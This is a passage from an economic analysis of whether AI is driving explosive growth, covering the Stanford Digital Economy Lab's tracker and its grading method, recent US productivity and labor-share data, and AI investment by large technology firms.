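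However, the 0.47 is for the whole economy, and the new starting point covers only part of it. His figure for businesses outside farming is 0.42 points a year since 2000, which gives a date of 2104. His rough figure of 0.2 points a year since 1990 gives 2190. The 47.3% and the 40% or so at which his own projection began cover different parts of the economy, so comparing them doesn't show that the share has been rising 0.7 points a year.

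The trend also fits several different economies. Capital's share, now 47.3%, would rise 0.47 points a year if the elasticity were 1.25 and effective capital grew about 9.4% a year faster than labor, or if the elasticity were 2 and effective capital grew 3.8% a year faster. If nothing changes, the share reaches 80% around 2106 in both cases, a little later than a straight line would suggest, because the log-odds formula slows the rise at higher shares. If AI permanently adds ten percentage points to the yearly improvement in capital, the date becomes 2065 with an elasticity of 1.25 and 2048 with an elasticity of 2. Faster investment would bring both dates forward.

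### What a trend can and cannot establish

Trend data can show whether growth has already left its usual range, and through the third quarter of 2026 it had not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour outside farming has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947. This rules out a large acceleration that began several years ago, unless most of it is missing from the statistics.

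Trend data can't rule out a break ahead, because a fast-growing part of the economy barely affects total growth while it is small. Christiano suggests that past accelerations may have happened this way, with one group outgrowing the rest of the world until it made up much of it. If an automated sector doubles every two years while everything else grows 2% a year, it adds 0.04 percentage points to annual growth when it is 0.1% of the economy, too little to notice. Seven years later it is 1% of the economy and adds 0.4 points, about as much as a mild boom. After another seven years it adds 4 points, and two years after that, 7.

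Finding such a sector wouldn't prove that a break was coming, either. Hanson notes that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the whole, but that it almost always slows once the size of the whole economy starts to limit it.

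## How does a tracker decide that a trend has changed?

Nordhaus hoped to keep a scoreboard of signs that growth was about to explode. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson directs, has published one since June 2026. Its Transformation Tracker grades 12 American economic series by how strongly they point toward explosive growth driven by AI. On July 1, 2026, the lab graded two series as strong evidence of such growth, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as evidence against it. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

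These grades depend heavily on what the lab compares the latest figures with. Under its method, a steady, long-running trend can count as strong evidence, while a real acceleration in growth can go unnoticed for a while.

### The 12 series

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It measures information capital in three ways, so these tests account for five of its 12 series. The lab added the other seven.

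| Series | Why AI-driven growth should raise it | Grade, July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | A shortage of workers no longer limits production | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Better technology yields more from the same labor and capital | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Output grows while hours of work stay level or fall | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be richer save less | Mild |
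| Capital share of income | Machines take over work, so their owners receive more of the income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Machines do more of the work along the whole supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | At least one industry gets close to needing no labor at any stage | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | AI runs on chips and other computing equipment | Mild |
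| Software as a share of software and research assets | Software becomes a more important kind of intellectual property | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of private capital other than housing | Intellectual property becomes a more important kind of capital | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | More machines use more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Computers and other machines need electricity | Mild |

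The lab dropped Nordhaus's estimate of how easily capital replaces labor because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. The omission probably matters little, since such estimates mostly describe older machines. The lab also dropped the capital-output ratio because it could move either way. It left out hidden productivity growth, which official accounts miss by definition, but plans to add it using GDP-B, its project to measure consumer benefits that GDP leaves out.

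The Stanford Digital Economy Lab favors direct measures of economic impact over "leading, speculative indicators", so AI has to change investment, incomes or output before most of these series can move. When the tracker was called the Takeoff Tracker, the lab also cautioned that its indicators were consistent with explosive growth but did not prove it was coming.

### Machines that make machines

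A factory with no workers can still depend on a lot of human labor, because people may have built its machines, mined its metals and driven its trucks. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this labor by measuring the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital across every stage of the supply chain.

For a product that needs several inputs, the share is

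N = k + a₁N₁ + a₂N₂ + …,

where k is the part of the price that goes directly to the final producer's owners. Each a is the part of the price that the producer spends on one input, and each N on the right is that input's own network-adjusted share.

Suppose a firm sells a computer for $1,000. It pays $100 in wages, spends $700 on parts and keeps $200 for its owners. If half the money spent on parts ends up with capital, the computer's network-adjusted capital share is 20% + (70% × 0.5) = 55%. Now suppose robots replace all the firm's workers, and the firm spends the same $100 per computer on replacing worn-out robots. If half the price of a robot ends up with capital, the share rises only to 60%, even though the firm no longer pays any wages.

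The share can reach 100% only if no stage needs paid human work, including making the robots. Philip Trammell, an economist who works on the tracker, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the share for American computers and electronics has been very stable at around 50%. In July, the lab described the electronics series as flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century.

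These two series could show a change that the ordinary capital share misses. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that in every standard model of automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero once automation goes far enough. Trammell thinks the outcome is less certain. If machines produce ten times as much of everything except human performances, but people soon have all they want and prices fall to a twentieth of their former level, spending on machine-made goods halves. Capital's share of income could then fall even though machines make those goods without human help.

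Trammell's central prediction is that this will not happen, because people will find new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that people would get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead spent it on things that had not existed in his time.

Even a share of 100% would not show how fast the economy could grow. If a set of machines takes a year to produce an equivalent set, and all its output goes into more machines, the stock can grow about 100% a year before accounting for wear, compared with only about 5% if it takes 20 years. *AI industrial takeoff* estimates this speed from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

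Another weakness of the series for the highest capital share is that capital income usually includes payments for land and minerals. An oil industry could therefore have a high share because its oil fields are valuable. A rise would mean much more if it came from an industry that builds machines.

### From raw figures to a grade

In a hypothetical example, a share of income has trended upward by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 and is typically about one point above or below that trend. The trend was 40% in 2010 and 42.7% in 2019.

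The lab first converts shares to log-odds, because a share cannot rise above 100% but a straight line can. This makes little difference to a share near 40%, so the example leaves it out. The lab then fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. In the simplest version, the figure for year t is

x = a + b × t + u,

where a and b set the height and slope of the line, and u is the distance from it. This distance tends to persist. If persistence is 0.8, a share that is one point above its trend this year will on average be 0.8 points above it next year and 0.64 the year after. The lab chooses how many past readings to use in predicting the next one.

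Next, the lab uses the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories up to 2019 and fits a new line to each. The lines differ because chance affects any short run of data. This step allows for the possibility that the real data gave a misleading trend.

The lab then simulates the years after 2019 as if each trend had flattened in 2010. In the example, the simulated figures scatter around 40%, although the original line had reached 42.7% by 2019.

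Finally, the lab averages the real data over the latest year and finds where that average falls among the simulated one-year averages:

| Position among the simulated values | Grade |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or lower | Contradictory |
| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral |
| 80th percentile up to the 95th | Mild |
| 95th percentile or higher | Strong |

In the example, if the one-year averages also scatter by about one point and the uncertainty about the line is small, mild evidence starts at 40.8% and strong evidence at 41.6%.

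### Why an old trend can score as strong

If the imaginary share keeps rising exactly as it did before 2019, it reaches 44.8% in 2026, far above the 41.6% needed for a strong grade, even though its trend hasn't changed. If its rise had slowed to half the old pace in 2010, it would be 42.4% in 2026 and still get a strong grade.

Now suppose another share was also at 40% in 2010 but was falling 0.3 points a year. In 2019, at 37.3%, it starts rising 0.4 points a year. By 2026, it is back to about its 2010 level, at 40.1%, and scores as neutral even though its trend has changed sharply.

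The lab intends both results. It counts a falling series as evidence only after the series recovers, and it counts a persistent upward trend as evidence in itself. The method therefore detects whether a series is high compared with 2010, not whether its trend has changed. Because 2010 is near the middle of the 1997 to 2019 period, the fitted value for that year is also close to the average for the whole period.

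The choice of year matters a lot. The next table shows how often a series would score as strong in 2026 if its old trend continued. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that one-year averages typically lie one point from the trend, and that the lab knows the true trend.

| Rise per year | Chance of "strong" if the comparison is flat from 2010 | Flat from 2019 | Old trend extended to 2026 |
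|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 points | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 points | 48% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.2 points | 94% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.3 points | Over 99% | 68% | 5% |

A strong grade also becomes easier to get over time. A series that rises 0.1 points a year has a 48% chance of scoring as strong in 2026 and a 64% chance in 2030, even if its trend doesn't change.

The tracker's two strong grades are for the capital share and the share of software and research in private capital, both of which the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trends "without signs of abatement". The accompanying research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), attributes the capital share's strong grade to "persistent growth".

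A long, steady rise in capital's share could reasonably count as evidence. An economy following Nordhaus's model would have one, and a tracker that compared the data only with an extension of the old trend would miss it. But a steady rise also fits other explanations, such as higher profits at firms with few rivals, and one that began long before modern AI can't show that modern AI has changed anything.

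Trammell's own work gives another reason for caution. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates and argues that capital and labor have complemented each other throughout modern history, and that the capital share in rich countries has moved between 20% and 40%. If this is right, the accumulation of machines probably did not cause the rise in capital's share before 2019. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas also mentioned research that finds no long-run fall in labor's share when the accounting rules are held constant. If that research is right, part of the tracker's evidence for a rising capital share would come from changes in those rules.

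A tracker would be more informative if it published two grades for each series, one against its 2010 level and one against its old trend. If the capital share were strong against its 2010 level but neutral against its old trend, that would fit a slow process that AI had not yet sped up. If it were strong on both, something would have changed since 2019, though AI would be only one possible cause.

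### How many signals would chance produce?

Even if every series had been flat since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of being graded mild or strong at any given time, including a 5% chance of being graded strong. Across 12 series, chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 mild or strong grades, 0.6 of them strong, and another 2.4 contradictory grades.

The July scoreboard has six grades of mild or better. If the series were independent, chance would produce six or more only about 2% of the time. The evidence for a change is weaker than that because several of the series move together. For example, output growth enters into both measures of productivity, and electricity is part of primary energy use.

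Suppose the 12 series were four groups of three, and the series in each group always received the same grade. Two groups scoring as mild or better would then be enough to produce six such grades, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The real series are neither fully independent nor perfectly grouped, so the true probability for flat series could lie between these examples or outside them.

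Some overlap comes from how the lab defines the series. Suppose firms own $4 of software for every $6 of research and $90 of other assets. If the software doubles in value, its share of the software and research total rises from 40% to 57%. Software and research together also rise from 10% to 13% of all assets, so one change raises two indicators.

A boom in building data centers could similarly raise three of the four series that the lab graded as mild. It would increase the share of computing equipment and the demand for electricity, and borrowing to pay for it could push up interest rates. This could happen before AI replaced many workers. The share of computing equipment can also rise when firms buy no extra computers, because the BEA values equipment at current prices and chips may become more expensive compared with other machines.

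Standard methods also tend to underestimate persistence in a series this short, with only 23 yearly figures from 1997 to 2019. If true persistence is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.6, the simulated range will be a quarter too narrow, and a flat series will score as strong about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Simulating alternative histories allows for some uncertainty about persistence, but it does not by itself correct this bias.

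The years up to 2019 also contain no pandemic, so a model fitted to them cannot separate a pandemic's aftereffects from the effects of AI. This matters for software's share of software and research, which the lab says has recovered since the pandemic and is now rising.

Each update is another chance for a false alarm. If yearly readings were independent, a flat series would have a 67% chance of scoring at least once in five years as mild or better, and a 23% chance of scoring at least once as strong. Real readings persist from one year to the next, so separate false alarms are less frequent but each one lasts longer. One strong reading is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed, and even several in a row may all come from the same shock.

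### A change between June and July

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's first scoreboard, for May 2026, had seven neutral series, three mild and two strong. On July 1, only the grade for real interest rates was different, having moved from neutral to mild. The lab kept the same description next to it, calling interest rates "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

A series that moves from just below the 80th percentile to just above it gets a new grade even though it has barely moved. A reading at the 81st percentile gets the same grade as one at the 94th, though the second is much more unusual. Exact percentiles would show how close each series is to a boundary and how far it has moved since the last update.

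In late July, the overview page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* still reported no decisive evidence. The lab revised its research note on August 10 to use the tracker's new name but left the May scoreboard in place. The lab updates the tracker monthly, so individual grades may have changed since July 1.

The Federal Reserve (2026) reached a similar view using its own indicators. In a note dated July 17, it found "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in total output and the labor market, but real effects in certain parts of the economy. This supports the lab's reading, although assessments of the American economy rely on much of the same official data and so share its errors.

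### Would the tracker notice an acceleration?

Growth rates vary a lot from year to year, so a modest acceleration is hard to detect. Suppose output normally grows 2% a year, and average growth over one year typically differs from that by 1.5 percentage points. Growth would then count as mild evidence of acceleration from about 3.3% and as strong evidence from about 4.5%. If AI permanently raised normal growth to 3%, which would be a very large change for a rich country, the series would still score as neutral or lower in more than half of all years, and as strong in only about 16%.

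The neutral grades for output and productivity are therefore stronger evidence against an explosion already under way than against a gradual acceleration. Growth of 20% a year would be far above the range of any plausible simulation. An extra half to one percentage point of growth might take several years of data to stand out, but the tracker uses only the latest year.

Using a one-year average also delays the signal. If growth jumped overnight from 2% to 6% a year, the average would be 3% after one quarter, 4% after two and 5% after three. It would pass the 4.5% needed for strong evidence only when the BEA published the third quarter's figures, about ten months after the jump. The delay can be longer for the capital-stock series, because the BEA publishes detailed estimates of the stock only once a year. Updating the tracker monthly doesn't make these figures available sooner.

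A shorter average would react faster but produce more false alarms. If quarterly errors are independent, averaging four quarters halves their typical size. A ten-month delay matters little if growth takes decades to build up, but it would use up much of the warning time if growth accelerated over two or three years.

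## What do output, productivity and labor's share of income show now?

The American economy has sped up since July 2026, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded output and productivity as neutral. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output can also be measured by adding up everyone's income, which gives an annual rate of 4.4%.

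U.S. GDP growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) charts growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton puts average growth since 1947 at 3.1%.

| Measure | Latest reading | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
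| Output of businesses outside farming, past four quarters | 2.6% | 2.1% a year in 2007–19 |
| Output per hour in the same businesses, past four quarters | 2.4% | 1.5% a year in 2007–19, 2.2% since 1947 |
| TFP, 2025 | 0.8% | 0.6% a year in 2007–19, 0.9% since 1987 |
| Labor's share of income, third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 63.9% in early 2000 |

Labor's share of income is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Output and productivity growth rates are all ordinary compared with the past 80 years.

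### How much is one quarter worth?

In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that output per hour outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. A month later, the BLS raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Nearly all of the change came from new data on output. The revision of 1.3 percentage points is larger than the difference between average productivity growth since late 2019 (2.3% a year) and in the previous business cycle (1.5%).

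Revisions of this size are common and can go up or down. Haver Analytics reported a large cut to the figure for late 2025. Quartz (2026) reported another cut for early 2026, which the BLS has since more than reversed.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates of productivity growth | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8%, then 1.8% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8%, then 0.3% | 1.4% |
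| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Average productivity growth over longer periods is much steadier than quarterly growth. Adding 1.3 points to one quarter's annualized growth rate raises the level of output per hour by about 0.3%. That lifted growth over four quarters from 2.1% to 2.4%, but raised the average since late 2019 by only about 0.05 points.

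The BLS also revises the labor share after publication. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gave the BLS's first figure for the second quarter of 2026 as 52.8%. In November, the BLS called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record, so it must have raised the second-quarter figure by then.

Growth is much faster in one official series, output per hour at corporations outside finance, which rose at an annual rate of 8.9% in the third quarter and 5.0% over the past year. These corporations produce about two thirds of the output of all nonfarm businesses. If the past year's growth rates for these corporations and for all nonfarm businesses were both right, productivity in the remaining third must have fallen by roughly 3%, which is hard to believe. The BLS calculates the corporate series from costs and incomes, and in November it cut its estimate of that series' growth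 for 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%.

In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour fell 0.1% over the past year and has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019.

### Is technology improving faster?

TFP is a better guide to technology than output per hour because it leaves out gains from extra equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes 0.9 percentage points of labor productivity growth in 2025 to more capital per hour, 0.4 to a changing mix of workers and 0.8 to TFP, down from 1.5 in 2024. TFP has grown an average of 1.0% a year since 2019, faster than in 2007–19 but no faster than in 2000–2014, which Nordhaus counted as a negative result in his test for a singularity.

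TFP can rise when factories run longer shifts or employees work harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates how much of TFP growth comes from such changes. TFP grew 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but with those changes excluded, it fell 0.4%. On these figures, more intensive use of existing workers and machines accounts for all of the growth.

That estimate is rough. Adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of about 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and American technology probably didn't get worse that quickly. The estimate also dates from August, before the government revised second-quarter output up, and leaves out the strong third quarter.

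The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the economy was in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. The model's results were also mixed when it used data only up to 1997, well into the computer boom, and labor productivity again indicated a higher chance of high growth than adjusted TFP did.

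A low probability today therefore doesn't rule out a boom, but the model's high-growth periods fall far short of a growth singularity. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) puts business productivity growth in 1996–2004, the most recent such boom, at 3.3% a year.

### AI or slower hiring?

Erik Brynjolfsson, whose lab publishes the tracker, argued in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter. If fewer workers had produced that much, each must have produced more on average. In March, Imas also saw signs of AI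 in the figures and wrote that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

Later data weakened this case. GDP growth in that fourth quarter is now estimated at 0.2% rather than 3.7%, which lowers average output for 2025 by about 0.2%. The BLS currently puts productivity growth at 2.3% for 2025, the year in which AI's gains were supposed to have arrived, down from 3.2% in 2024.

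The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raised two other doubts. Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which is a reason to check his figures but doesn't make them wrong. Spending on AI infrastructure can also raise GDP before anyone uses AI to work more productively.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a different explanation in July in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He compares the years since 2022 with 2013–2019. Labor productivity growth nearly doubled, from 1.3% to 2.4% a year. Output growth barely changed, but growth in the amount of labor slowed by about 1.3 percentage points.

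Luck thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then let the surplus shrink. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, predicted neither that slowdown nor faster productivity growth. He likens the pattern to the recovery after 2009, when output per hour rose because employers had cut hours. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output accelerated.

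The third quarter of 2026 doesn't fit that account well. Output outside farming grew at a 4.9% annual rate while hours stayed flat, so cuts in hours contributed nothing to the quarter's productivity gain. Firms got more output from the same hours, as Brynjolfsson's account predicts. But a rush of orders can also raise output per hour for a few months by keeping existing staff and machines busier. Hamilton also noted, from the first GDP estimate, that the big difference from the previous quarter was in inventories, goods that firms had produced but not yet sold. Firms that overstock may produce less later.

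Over longer periods, the answer depends on the starting point:

| Yearly growth, private business outside farming | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1% | 2.7% | +0.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.1 |
| Output per hour | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |

Measured from one business-cycle peak to the next, nearly all of the improvement in productivity growth comes from faster output growth. Luck's comparison starts in 2013, when hours were growing quickly as employers rehired after the recession, so slower growth in hours explains nearly all of the improvement there. Hours rose 1.0% in 2023, stayed flat in 2024 and rose 0.4% in 2025.

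Slow growth in hours worked would not rule out an effect from AI, because machines that replaced workers would also slow it. Luck's comparison of industries is therefore better evidence than his national totals, but it ends in 2024, so it can't show whether AI has started to matter since then.

Other economists who compare industries also find little clear sign that AI is raising productivity. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, uses data to 2025 and finds that sectors that adopted AI more widely contributed more to the pickup in productivity, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link is more than twice as strong if he leaves out retail, where productivity accelerated with little AI, though he warns against dropping a sector because it is inconvenient. According to Axios' *Productivity is booming —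 but AI may not be the reason* (2026), Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that productivity is growing faster in high-AI industries, but that this was already true before the pandemic.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small, and points to the wave of new businesses and job changes that followed the pandemic. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) adds that people who found better jobs then have stayed in them and grown more skilled.

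AI may still account for some of the more recent growth. Firms can shed surplus workers only once, so this becomes a less convincing explanation the longer productivity keeps growing while hours stay stable. The evidence supports a real improvement since the 2010s, but AI's part in it is uncertain.

We would learn little about a singularity even if Brynjolfsson won his bet on productivity growth. He bet the economist Robert Gordon that it would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, according to the geekway blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so he would win even if it dropped to about 0.8% for the rest of the decade.

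### Software's half

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger role for technology by looking at software as a whole. It estimates that software and software research contributed half of the 2% average growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the 1.2 percentage point acceleration since 2012–2017.

Software can add to labor productivity growth in two ways. Firms can give each worker more software, and the industry that makes it can become more productive. If software earns 5% of all income and the amount per hour of work grows 10% a year, the first adds 0.5 points to labor productivity growth. If software producers make up 6% of the economy and their TFP grows 8% a year, the second adds about another 0.5 points. Software can therefore supply half of a country's productivity growth while the industry that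 makes it remains a small part of the economy.

Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI is already materially affecting official productivity figures. But their 50% figure covers all software, including payroll systems and phone apps, and most of the period came before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Official statistics make it hard to isolate AI's effect. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains that the BLS captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that firms use.

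This finding is compatible with Luck's, because he asked whether the industries most exposed to AI had improved the most since 2022, while Bontadini and colleagues added up the contribution of a type of capital over a longer period. A large contribution from software also doesn't imply that growth will keep accelerating. A later draft, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), reports evidence consistent with Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and with firms having invested too little in the reorganization that AI requires.

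### Is the pickup only American?

*Pro-productivity policies in the US* (2025) describes American productivity growth as matching or outpacing that of most other advanced economies. This suggests that something specific to the US is helping, because European firms can use most of the same AI systems. If access to AI were enough to raise productivity, growth should have picked up in Europe too.

Investment is one candidate. Jonathan Haskel, one of Bontadini's co-authors, gives a central estimate that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe. The estimates, in a talk abstract posted by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, are based on recent trends in software and other intangible investment. Another candidate is the job changes and new businesses that Syverson mentions, which are unrelated to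 AI.

A productivity pickup led by America could still have a technological cause. Europe largely missed the productivity boom of the late 1990s, even though its firms could buy the same computers. But a growth singularity would need machines that easily replace workers, and those should be profitable wherever wages are high. A pickup confined to one country for many years would be weak evidence that such machines had arrived.

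### Why is labor's share falling?

Labor's share of income in businesses outside farming has fallen 11.2 percentage points since early 2000, or 0.42 points a year. Nordhaus found the same pace for these businesses in his data since 2000. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes a long decline from the early 2000s, a stable period in the 2010s and a new drop after the pandemic.

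Much of the latest drop came from a burst of inflation. The BLS's figures for costs and prices imply a labor share of about 54.0% in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the prices businesses received for their output rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while labor costs per unit of output rose 0.9%. That gap lowered labor's share by about 0.8 percentage points, more than half of its fall since the first quarter. If wages catch up, some of that fall will reverse.

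Machines are only one possible cause of the longer decline.

| Explanation | How it lowers labor's share | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines take over paid work | The share falls most where firms automate most, and costs fall there too |
| Market power | Firms with few rivals charge more | Prices rise relative to costs without extra automation |
| Weaker bargaining power | Workers get less for the same work | Pay lags most where unions or job options have shrunk |
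| Offshoring | Firms move labor-intensive work abroad | The share falls most in industries that import more of their inputs |
| Housing | Rents and the rental value of homes grow | The fall disappears when housing is left out |
| Depreciation | More income goes to replacing short-lived assets | The fall disappears after subtracting depreciation |
| Measurement | Taxes or accounting rules distort the share | The fall disappears after a correction |

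Of the possible explanations for the record low in labor's share of income, the rental value of owner-occupied homes is the easiest to rule out, because the BLS leaves those homes out of its business figures.

Depreciation matters more as firms buy more software and chips, which need replacing sooner than buildings. Suppose a firm produces $100, pays workers $55 and spends $15 replacing old equipment. Labor gets 55% of the total, or about 65% of what is left after replacement. If pay then falls to $53 and replacement costs rise to $18, labor's share of the total drops two points, but its share of the remainder is still about 65%. The BLS share does not deduct replacement costs.

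Profits fit the market-power explanation. At corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the past year while labor cost per unit fell 0.8%. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), finds that the return on these companies' capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. Better machines could also raise returns, but strong competition should eventually pass those gains on to customers through lower prices, so returns that stay high for many years would point toward market power.

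McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, names weaker bargaining power, technology and globalization as the main forces behind the decline in labor's share, and adds that globalization is slowing. Globalization therefore explains the decline in the 2000s better than in the 2020s. The New York Fed finds that labor's share recently fell within industries, rather than because output shifted toward industries where that share is lower. This fits automation, market power and bargaining power about equally well. It also fits offshoring if companies move only some stages of their work.

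According to the same New York Fed analysis, the decline in labor's share since the pandemic looks much like the declines in earlier cycles. Labor's share tends to rise in a recession and fall in the recovery. Before 2000 it usually rose again late in an expansion, but it hardly did in the next two cycles.

Tariffs distort the share more directly. If a business produces $100 of output, pays workers $53 and owes the government $3 in customs duties, the BLS calculates a labor share of 53%. But only $97 is available to workers and owners, and workers get 54.6% of that. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes and finds no decline in labor's share between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026.

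This is good evidence that AI had not noticeably reduced labor's share by then, but it doesn't cover the 1.3-point fall over the next two quarters. Tariffs alone could explain that fall only if they had taken an extra 2.4% of business output within six months, which is an implausibly large increase.

Cloud computing also makes AI's effects harder to find in these figures. If a law firm buys its own servers, the income they generate counts as the firm's capital income, but if it rents AI through the cloud, that income is recorded at the provider. Bontadini and colleagues point out that this mostly moves capital income between industries without changing the national total. But if a few AI companies can charge far more than their costs, the national capital share may be biased upward, even if machines have replaced few workers elsewhere.

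## What do investment and financial markets imply?

Output and income figures measure what has already happened. Investment and asset prices also depend on the expectations of people who lose money if they are wrong. Large technology companies are investing as though AI will soon earn far more than it did a few years ago. Government bond yields give no clear sign that investors expect explosive growth, but yields would be a poor guide even if investors did expect it.

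### How much are technology firms spending?

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
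| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, including one that Meta raised in April from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. No company had given an official figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and statements about future capacity.

These totals cover the whole world and include warehouses and offices, so the comparison with the American economy is rough. They also leave out smaller builders of data centers, such as Elon Musk's xAI and four firms that rent out computing power, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment, which was about 1.5% of GDP.

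Rising spending also adds directly to growth for as long as the rise lasts. An increase from 1.2% to 2.4% of GDP could add up to 1.2 percentage points to American growth in 2026, though the true effect is smaller because the firms build partly abroad and import much of their equipment.

### What would make the spending worthwhile?

Wachter and Wachter calculate the increase in productivity that would justify the spending. They assume that investors in AI want a return of 15% a year and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year, so every $100 of equipment must earn $40 a year. If AI were no more productive than before, extra data centers would earn less than that and firms wouldn't build them. In the model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to AI's productivity.

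In 2022, the five firms spent $155 billion. If all of that went to replacing worn-out equipment, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027, they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. About $1,400 billion of that replaces worn-out equipment, and the other $1,050 billion raises the total they own to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times the original amount. For the investment to be worthwhile, productivity must have risen by the same factor.

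"Productivity" here is defined so that a 2.7-fold rise multiplies the AI sector's output by 2.7 once the firms have added the new equipment. With the equipment the sector already has, the same rise increases output by 93%, so it is equivalent to a rise in TFP of about 1.9-fold. To earn the required return, the firms would need about $670 billion a year from their AI equipment before paying to replace any of it.

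The GDP estimate also assumes that a third of the AI sector's output goes to the owners of its capital. If $100 of equipment must earn $40, it must support $120 of output. The extra $1,050 billion of equipment then implies about $1,260 billion of extra output, or roughly 5% of GDP in the model.

Wachter and Wachter then add the possibility of further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

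| Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

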